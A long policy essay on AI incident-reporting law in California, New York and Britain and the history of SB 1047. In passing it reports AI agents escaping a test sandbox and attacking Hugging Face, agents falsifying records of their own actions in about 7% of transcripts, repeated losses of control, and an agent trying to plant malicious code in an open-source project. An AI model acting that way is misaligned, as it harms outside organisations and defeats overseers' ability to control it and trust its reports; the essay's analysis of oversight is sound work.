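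On 10 August, Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Snow is a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports. He is clearly right about the first three kinds of incident, since nobody died or was hurt and there is no sign of damage on that scale.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR published findings that agents had explored ways of hiding what they did. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successfully falsified records of an agent's actions, although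 METR considered the falsification small in scale.

A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI should have reported the deception, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state's emergency office later defended its position, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Under California's interpretation of SB 53, OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state. Its public statement in July and its technical report in August were voluntary. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement. SB 53 would have required it to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours only if the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic's disclosure was also voluntary because none of the July incidents triggered the law, according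 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model. A separate California law requires companies to disclose data breaches, but only when they are the ones hacked. Neither law required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the Australian government that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

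Even where SB 53 applies, outsiders may not know whether companies are obeying it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### California, New York and the British proposal

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's reporting rules, including the definition of an incident. Both laws apply to models trained with more computing power than the main threshold in Biden's executive order. The table also covers the British government's October 2026 proposal, which is still only an intention.

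| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | UK proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Enforceable from January 2027 | Under consideration |
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | "Serious incidents and near misses", not yet defined |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Not settled |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident happened | None yet |
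| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | None yet |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not settled |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None yet |

New York's deadline is stricter because it is shorter and can start before the company has finished investigating, since reasonable belief is enough to trigger it. This makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging an internal review. New York originally set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

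In both states, smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties in the table apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws also regulate companies' safety frameworks and other disclosures.

Neither state will publish individual reports. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York's new office must do so from January 2028. The public may learn how many incidents companies reported, but not which company had them. California's law and the text published by the New York State Senate both let officials pass reports to other parts of government.

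New York uses the same definition, so its faster deadline would have made no difference if its officials had read the law as California's did. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. This would be useful, but the sentence Engadget quotes doesn't mention reporting. The change would also leave out an agent that broke a website's rules to collect public data.

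In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would include measures on identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The bill, then in the House of Lords, is mainly about protecting essential services from cyberattacks.

Including near misses would be an important improvement on the American laws. The failed attack on the Education Department, for example, might count even though it did no apparent harm. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the government had only promised to consider most of these measures. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes her as saying there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

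She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. This would make it much less useful, because a hospital can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and even if it notices one, it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone which company was testing it. Hugging Face correctly recognised an autonomous agent, but OpenAI had to identify the agents as its own.

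### What happened when officials asked

House members asked OpenAI to provide internal logs of the Hugging Face incident by 24 August, and the company provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October. He asked why it had continued testing after seeing signs of trouble, and for a list of every similar incident since the company's founding. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately urged OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators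 from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The senators' letters were requests, and Congress would need a subpoena to compel answers.

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

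California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27 such incidents.

The gap between 80 and 27 is worrying, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI hid more than 50 cyberattacks. The 80 are losses of control that the company itself reported, and many of them may have affected nobody outside it. OpenAI says it has been transparent with Bonta's office. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), it complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

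Bonta brought the case under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on its definition of an incident. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company.

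Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but are based inside the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on 12 September. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

How much the evaluators can contribute will depend on the terms they work under. METR's assessment of the Hugging Face attack was unusually informative, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for it. But its team of three had only six days at the company. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation had worked. Hawley complained that they also couldn't query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. An evaluator permanently embedded at the company under the same restrictions still couldn't tell a government what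 the company knew in May.

### Should reporting be voluntary?

There are good reasons to let companies report voluntarily and in confidence. An organisation that has just learned of a weakness needs time to fix it before it becomes public, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for leaving publicity to the victims. Companies may also say more if they don't expect punishment. OpenAI gave Bonta a count of its failures, and he used it in a lawsuit against the company, which has probably made other developers more wary of disclosing theirs.

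Voluntary reporting is also more flexible. Legislators have to define an incident in advance, and California's definition did not cover the first major case, an attack that OpenAI could still disclose voluntarily.

A voluntary system gives governments the least information about the companies that are least willing to share it. Until Meta disclosed an incident on 6 August, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly admitted failures of this kind. KQED noted that the others' silence didn't mean they had no failures to report, so a government that relies on voluntary disclosure can't tell whether a company that reports nothing is careful or secretive.

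Confidential reporting can also keep other companies from learning about a problem. Anthropic went back through its own tests because OpenAI had published what happened. If OpenAI had told only a government office, Anthropic would not have had that reason to check unless officials had passed on a warning.

The law can require companies to report incidents without making every report public. California and New York already combine mandatory reporting with confidentiality, so the better objection to their laws is that they cover too little. The evidence from 2026 supports a duty to report, but that duty should start when a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if nobody is hurt. The developer should also have to tell the affected organisation. Lighter penalties for companies that report promptly would preserve some of the candour of a voluntary system.

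A broader duty would produce many more reports, including trivial ones. OpenAI expects some of the organisations it notified to conclude that nothing worrying happened. The office receiving the reports would need enough technical staff to pick out the serious cases. Neither state designed its system for dozens of reports from one company.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would need to come with proper monitoring of agents as they run. Such monitoring is probably the most important addition, given how long some of these incidents took to emerge.

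The duty would also have to cover people who test models for someone else. Meta's incident happened during tests by the security firm Irregular. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. A law that applied only to developers would not have covered this attempt unless AISI had told Anthropic about it.

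## Why has the United Kingdom not passed a frontier AI law?

Labour promised in 2024 to regulate frontier developers by law, but by early December 2026 its government had not published a bill. Ministers first delayed the bill, then planned a broader one, and now argue that voluntary testing already meets Britain's needs. They probably also feared that Britain would lose investment and the cooperation of American companies if it passed a law. That fear is reasonable, but the case for relying on companies' voluntary cooperation became much weaker in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model from AISI.

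### What Labour promised

In August 2023 the Commons technology committee, aware that time was short, urged ministers to include a "tightly focused" AI law in that November's King's Speech, which lists the government's bills for the coming session of Parliament. With an election approaching, MPs could not otherwise pass one until the end of 2025, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Rishi Sunak's government did not take the advice.

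Sunak's ministers moved slightly towards regulation in February 2024, when they argued in their response to the white paper consultation that the government might eventually need to impose targeted, binding requirements on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. But ministers wanted to legislate only if existing protections were inadequate and they were not confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures properly.

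In its manifesto that June, Labour promised, without any such conditions, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The new government was vaguer in the King's Speech in July. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, but did not include an AI bill in its list of bills.

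Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the clearest description of the bill at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024. He thought the voluntary testing agreements were working and wanted to make them legally binding. He also planned to turn AISI, which was part of his department, into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. He pledged to legislate within the next year.

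Kyle was proposing two changes. Binding agreements would prevent a developer that had agreed to testing from backing out without breaking the law. Putting the institute on a statutory footing would mean a minister could no longer redirect it with an announcement, as Kyle himself did three months later. Parliament could make either change without the other. For example, it could establish AISI in law without giving it the power to demand a model.

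The government never published a draft, so the most important details are unknown. They include the penalty for refusing a test, whether the duty would cover a company that had never signed an agreement, and whether a bad result could delay a launch.

### How the bill slipped

In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas but now did not expect to do so before the summer. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill, covering copyright as well as safety, which would take at least another year.

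Broadening the bill made it much harder to pass. Frontier safety rules would affect a few companies, but copyright was a dispute between the whole technology industry and musicians, writers and publishers. That dispute had already dominated the final stages of a separate data bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

By December 2025 LabourList was attributing the lack of progress to "competing priorities". A month later, a member of the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" and that companies didn't know whether to prepare for heavy rules or none (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A new session began in May 2026, again without a frontier AI bill. In the Lords proceedings of 16 July 2026, the minister answered questions about AI legislation by pointing to AISI and to a bill on "regulation for growth". Part of that bill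 would let regulators relax rules for companies trying out new products.

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that July and promoted Narayan, the AI minister, to the cabinet, but did not revive the bill. Mondaq expects the next King's Speech in late 2027 at the earliest.

### Three explanations for the delay

Kyle made his pledge the day after Donald Trump won the presidential election. In February 2025, one of the Guardian's sources said that a version of the bill existed but that Trump's return had left it in doubt. That month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration from the Paris AI summit. In August 2026, Sandle of Reuters described Britain's light-touch approach as closer to the American one than to the European Union's.

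The timing fits this explanation, but the sources are anonymous and ministers have never given it as their reason. It also doesn't explain why Sunak's government declined to legislate while Joe Biden was president and was imposing his own duties on developers. Burnham now disagrees openly with Trump about international guardrails but still has no bill.

**Growth and investment.** This explanation has more public evidence behind it, because ministers often talk about growth. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that AI growth zones, where the government speeds up planning permission for data centres, had brought in more than £28 billion of private investment. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, noted that many of the beneficiaries were American companies (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

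Some members of the Lords see the government as too deferential to technology companies and worried that regulation would slow growth. In a November 2024 debate, one objected that Kyle wanted the government to treat technology companies like nation states (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate*, 2024). Another later said that "the UK fears impeding growth" and looks at Europe as a warning, according to Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring site. Lord Hunt, who wants safeguards on superintelligent AI, said he understood why ministers did not want to seem to overregulate a sector in which Britain ranks third in the world for investment.

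This argument against the bill that Labour promised is weaker than it looks. Binding rules for a handful of companies would place no direct duties on the thousands of British firms that build products on their models. However, those few companies are also major investors, and they could invest less if the rules annoyed them. Ministers have not published an estimate of how much investment a testing law would put at risk.

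One reason is that a frontier AI law is difficult to draft. In December 2025 Narayan said the government wanted its approach to AI law to "remain adaptable in the face of inevitable AI change" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). eWeek points out that a testing law would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with software tools, passwords and internet access, which can do far more damage. California had similar trouble with its definition of a safety incident, which officials decided did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

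California and New York passed frontier AI laws, and both amended or debated their rules as problems appeared. Parliament could do the same by putting the duties in an act and letting ministers update the technical definitions through regulations, which are quicker to change. Drafting problems could justify a delay of months, but they do not adequately explain why the government has gone more than two years without publishing a draft.

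### Narayan's defence of voluntary testing

The government says Britain already gets the benefits of a law without having one. Narayan gave the fullest version of this argument to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. He said that what matters is whether Britain can examine models and reduce their risks before release. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law, and he said Britain was the only other country that could test closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He argued that Britain had earned this access by building an institute whose expertise the companies valued, so anyone who wanted to replace the arrangement should show that the alternative would work better.

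Narayan had a good example in AISI's testing of Claude Mythos Preview. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to the model, and that it published findings six days after Anthropic announced it. A legal right to test models would have been of little use without staff who could work that quickly.

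The lack of a legal precedent is a less persuasive reason. Other countries had not tried compulsory access, but that does not mean it would fail. The American testing agreements are voluntary too, so they provide little evidence of what a law would achieve.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, questioned the quality of AISI's access. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, because an institute can run many tests on a model and still not have time to check the version that customers receive.

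Maynard then asked whether Britain could stop a release. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan replied, adding that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either. He argued that Britain should therefore put more effort into defending itself against dangerous models than into trying to contain them. A British law would indeed not keep a freely downloadable Chinese model out of criminals' hands, but that is a reason to have defences as well as rules. A British hospital may be attacked by criminals using a Chinese model while depending on an American one, and a law could at least affect how the American company sells its model in Britain.

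Narayan told MPs he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for testing, and in August he told Reuters that ministers would look at regulation if they decided it would help protect the public. The government has in effect returned to the Conservative position of February 2024, which was to legislate once voluntary measures had proved inadequate.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI tested that position. In July, Narayan had called Britain's access "very tenuous" but argued for leaving the arrangement alone because it worked. After September, he could no longer say that it worked for every important model. A single refusal may not justify a new law, but if ministers will legislate when voluntary access fails, they should say how many refusals would count as failure.

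Ministers also point to existing rules. In a written answer of 28 April 2026, Narayan repeated that the government wants most AI regulated "at the point of use". In May, when an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, he cited those rules and new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). These measures may well protect the public from harmful chatbots, but none of them lets officials examine an unreleased model for its ability to attack a power grid.

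### Parliament pushes back

Several groups of parliamentarians wanted a law by the autumn of 2026, but they did not want the same one.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, argued in June for a law covering the whole economy. He wanted Parliament to give AI principles statutory force and businesses to appoint AI officers. He also wanted labels to help deal with the use of artists' work, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026). Another Conservative, Lord Harper, replied that existing regulators should apply the principles and that he did not support a single AI regulator. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, citing the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights.

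On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a narrower and much more drastic proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the nonprofit ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the human authorities responsible for it. ControlAI's draft text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also give the government powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that someone could use to build such a system. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in the US Congress, part of a wider movement described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

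The definition avoids relying on a measure of computing power that might soon be out of date. But nobody may know that a system can defeat human control until it has done so, so in practice the ban would depend mostly on the powers over precursors. Those powers could reach ordinary frontier research if officials defined precursors broadly, but the ban might come too late if they defined them narrowly.

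The government said the bill was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to support the bill, and the government declined again (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, because the government controls most of the time in the Commons. Parliament listed the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first chance of a full debate, for 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate it that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had debated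 Sobel's bill six days earlier. It is unclear whether someone formally objected to the bill or MPs ran out of time.

Some peers instead proposed amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre as a last resort. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the system elsewhere. This is true of a model running abroad, for example in Virginia, but it is a weaker objection to a power to shut down a British data centre in an emergency.

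### Ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal. Its report *Guardrails for Growth* called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists the ten weaknesses the committee found. The right-hand column compares each one with the position in late 2026.

| Gap the committee identified | Position in late 2026 |
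|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Each developer chooses its own |
| No legal power to access models | AISI tests what companies offer |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI can check some claims if the company cooperates |
| Too little control over training, testing, internal use and containment | Companies supervise themselves; several lost control of agents during tests |
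| No compulsory safety assessment before a high-risk system's release | Developers decide what to test and when to launch |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Ministers have promised to consider it |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development or release | Narayan concedes that ministers cannot stop a release |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A developer cannot reliably recall a model that people have copied |
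| Inadequate liability and redress | Responsibility is unclear where several companies contribute to a product |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Contracts and financial pressures discourage staff from speaking out |

The bill Kyle described in 2024 would have dealt directly with only the second of these, though binding tests might also have helped with the third and fifth. The committee asked for far more than Labour had promised. It wanted a regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. A major change to a model's capabilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment.

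The committee also disputed the idea that rules are bad for growth. It used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that small businesses in particular would adopt AI more confidently if they trusted the safeguards, and thought Britain could export its expertise in testing. However, the £400 billion estimate doesn't measure how much of that potential growth depends on a safety law.

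### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

Under the committee's plan, AISI would keep testing models, and a new statutory regulator would enforce the rules. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The committee wanted everyone to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge a decision.

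This division keeps the technical question of how likely a model is to help an attacker separate from the political question of how much of that risk the public should bear. If AISI answered both, a company whose launch it blocked could not easily tell whether its model had failed a test or the testers had become more cautious. AISI might also be reluctant to admit that a test was flawed after using it to stop a release.

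Companies may also be more open with a tester that cannot punish them. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it's much harder to require the frequent, frank contact that helped AISI test OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025.

A third reason is that AISI also needs supervision. Its test agents took unauthorised actions against outsiders in July 2026, and if AISI were the regulator, it would have to investigate itself.

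The main arguments for a single body are speed and knowledge. AISI already has little time with a model before launch. With two bodies, its staff would have to explain any alarming result to the other organisation, which would then have to understand the evidence, hear the company's side and make a decision. The two bodies would also compete for the same few experts. Britain's medicines regulator combines the two roles, examining the evidence on a new drug and deciding whether to license it. It doesn't depend on a drug company's goodwill, because the company can't sell the drug without a licence.

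The Ada Lovelace Institute had already criticised the gap between testing and enforcement. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute found AISI technically excellent but, in MLex's words, "disconnected from regulatory action". The institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. Creating that regulator would not fix the problem if AISI's findings still did not reach it.

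This is also the hardest part of the committee's plan to get right. Companies will tell AISI less if it must pass everything it learns to the regulator, because they will treat its testers as inspectors. But if AISI can keep its findings to itself, the regulator may not learn of a dangerous model until after the launch. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* offers a partial solution by proposing an independent regulator with licensing and shutdown powers and its own scientific advisory group.

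The committee is probably right to keep AISI and the regulator separate, provided that the law also links them. The law could require AISI to report to the regulator only results that cross published danger thresholds, and to do so within a day. The regulator could then briefly delay the release while its own technical staff examined the evidence. Companies would be somewhat less candid with AISI, but only about the most serious findings, where the public has the strongest claim to know that someone can act.

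### Burnham chooses a compact first

Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026 that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. AISI had advised him that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

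He proposed four guardrails: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check the developers' work, and AI must serve the public good. He wants the G20 to agree to them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

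The second and third guardrails resemble several of the select committee's demands. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the official account of his evidence, asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation. It commits the government to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but does not mention a frontier AI bill. The government does not appear to have replied to *Guardrails for Growth* by early December. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee.

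Ministers have been much more willing to spend money than to legislate. The autumn budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for public services. AISI's annual budget is already about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The extra money will help AISI examine models, but it does not give AISI the power to make companies hand them over.

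An international agreement would have an advantage over a British law because most frontier developers are based abroad. But it would be slow, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The select committee supported international rules but warned ministers not to let the negotiations delay safeguards at home. The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027, around the earliest date for the next King's Speech. Burnham doesn't have to wait for either, because a government can introduce a bill mid-session even if it was not in the King's Speech.

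## Why did binding rules in the United States come from the states?

State legislators acted because Congress had not. California was the obvious place to start because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there, and Democrats control both the legislature and the governor's office. The state's first attempt, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

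### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in Biden's executive order. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

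The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar severity. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

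Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything except training and evaluation. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

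Under California's proposal, developers would have judged the risk of their models themselves, without the state licensing models in advance. The state's attorney general could have gone to court if he thought a developer was wrong. That would still have given California much more power to act on a dangerous release than AISI or CAISI has.

A court would mainly have considered whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. A judge could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether staff had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. The attorney general could seek penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first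 violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model that only just met the cost threshold. The attorney general could also ask for damages, or for an injunction before anyone was hurt.

### Anthropic asks for changes

Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. The bill was stricter then, and would have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state seek large penalties for an inadequate protocol even if no harm had occurred.

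Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. It had spent months writing its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product launch. It proposed that California make each developer publish a protocol but let the developer decide its contents. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

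Wiener accepted many of these requests. In August he removed the planned agency from the bill, limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the other changes. Developers would no longer have to specify all their tests before training, when they could not know what the model would be able to do. The amendments also removed the bill's reference to perjury and its rules on uniform pricing. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and describes the changes favourably, but the final text confirms his account of them.

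Wiener turned down other requests. The bill still required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days, and it still required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Its whistleblower protections still covered contractors. The bill no longer created a new agency, but it gave that agency's main tasks to an existing one, supervised by a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine.

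Wiener's concessions moved Anthropic from opposition to lukewarm approval. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill now seemed to be halfway between the original version and the company's own proposal. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign.

### Everyone else's objections

OpenAI's main objection was that a state would do the regulating. In a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that national security and competition with China called for federal rules rather than a patchwork of state laws. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the new board but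 objected to California supervising them, not to what they would do.

In the letter, OpenAI cited Biden's executive order as evidence that the federal government was already acting, but Trump revoked the order five months later. OpenAI also named three bills in Congress that it supported. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third would have funded AI education. None would have imposed safety duties on OpenAI, and Congress did not pass any of them before its session ended.

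Meta's case was more technical. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, complained in June that the bill would make companies meet testing standards that did not exist and would place "unrealistic obligations" on open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In the final text, the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled, not to copies of open models that others had downloaded. But before releasing an open model, Meta would still have had to consider what someone else might turn it into, which is much harder than assessing a model that stays on a company's own servers.

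Some of the other criticism was exaggerated. Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by the startup investor Y Combinator, claiming that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), that claim came from the bill's perjury clause, which would have punished developers for lying to the state about a model's design or testing. Wiener removed the clause anyway.

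Supporters answered that the $100 million threshold left out nearly all startups. Opponents pointed out that startups build on free models from larger companies, which might stop releasing them. Mozilla (2024), developer of the open-source Firefox browser, shared this concern. It joined Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI in a letter on 8 August that set out risks and benefits, and it praised Wiener's staff for their "open and constructive dialogue".

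Companies also warned that developers would leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. He recalled that technology companies had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law and had stayed. However, that precedent doesn't rule out that a company might respond to a strict law by withholding a model from Californians.

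Eight members of Congress, all Democrats from California, urged Newsom to veto the bill. In a letter of 19 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members welcomed the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who runs xAI. The state senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 9.

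### Why Newsom said no

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that California should not wait for a catastrophe or leave the matter to the federal government. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether someone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for a basic task. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

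Newsom's criticism about size is reasonable, but it supported covering more models, yet he also warned against holding back innovation. Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and said he would have welcomed this advice while there was still time to change it (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

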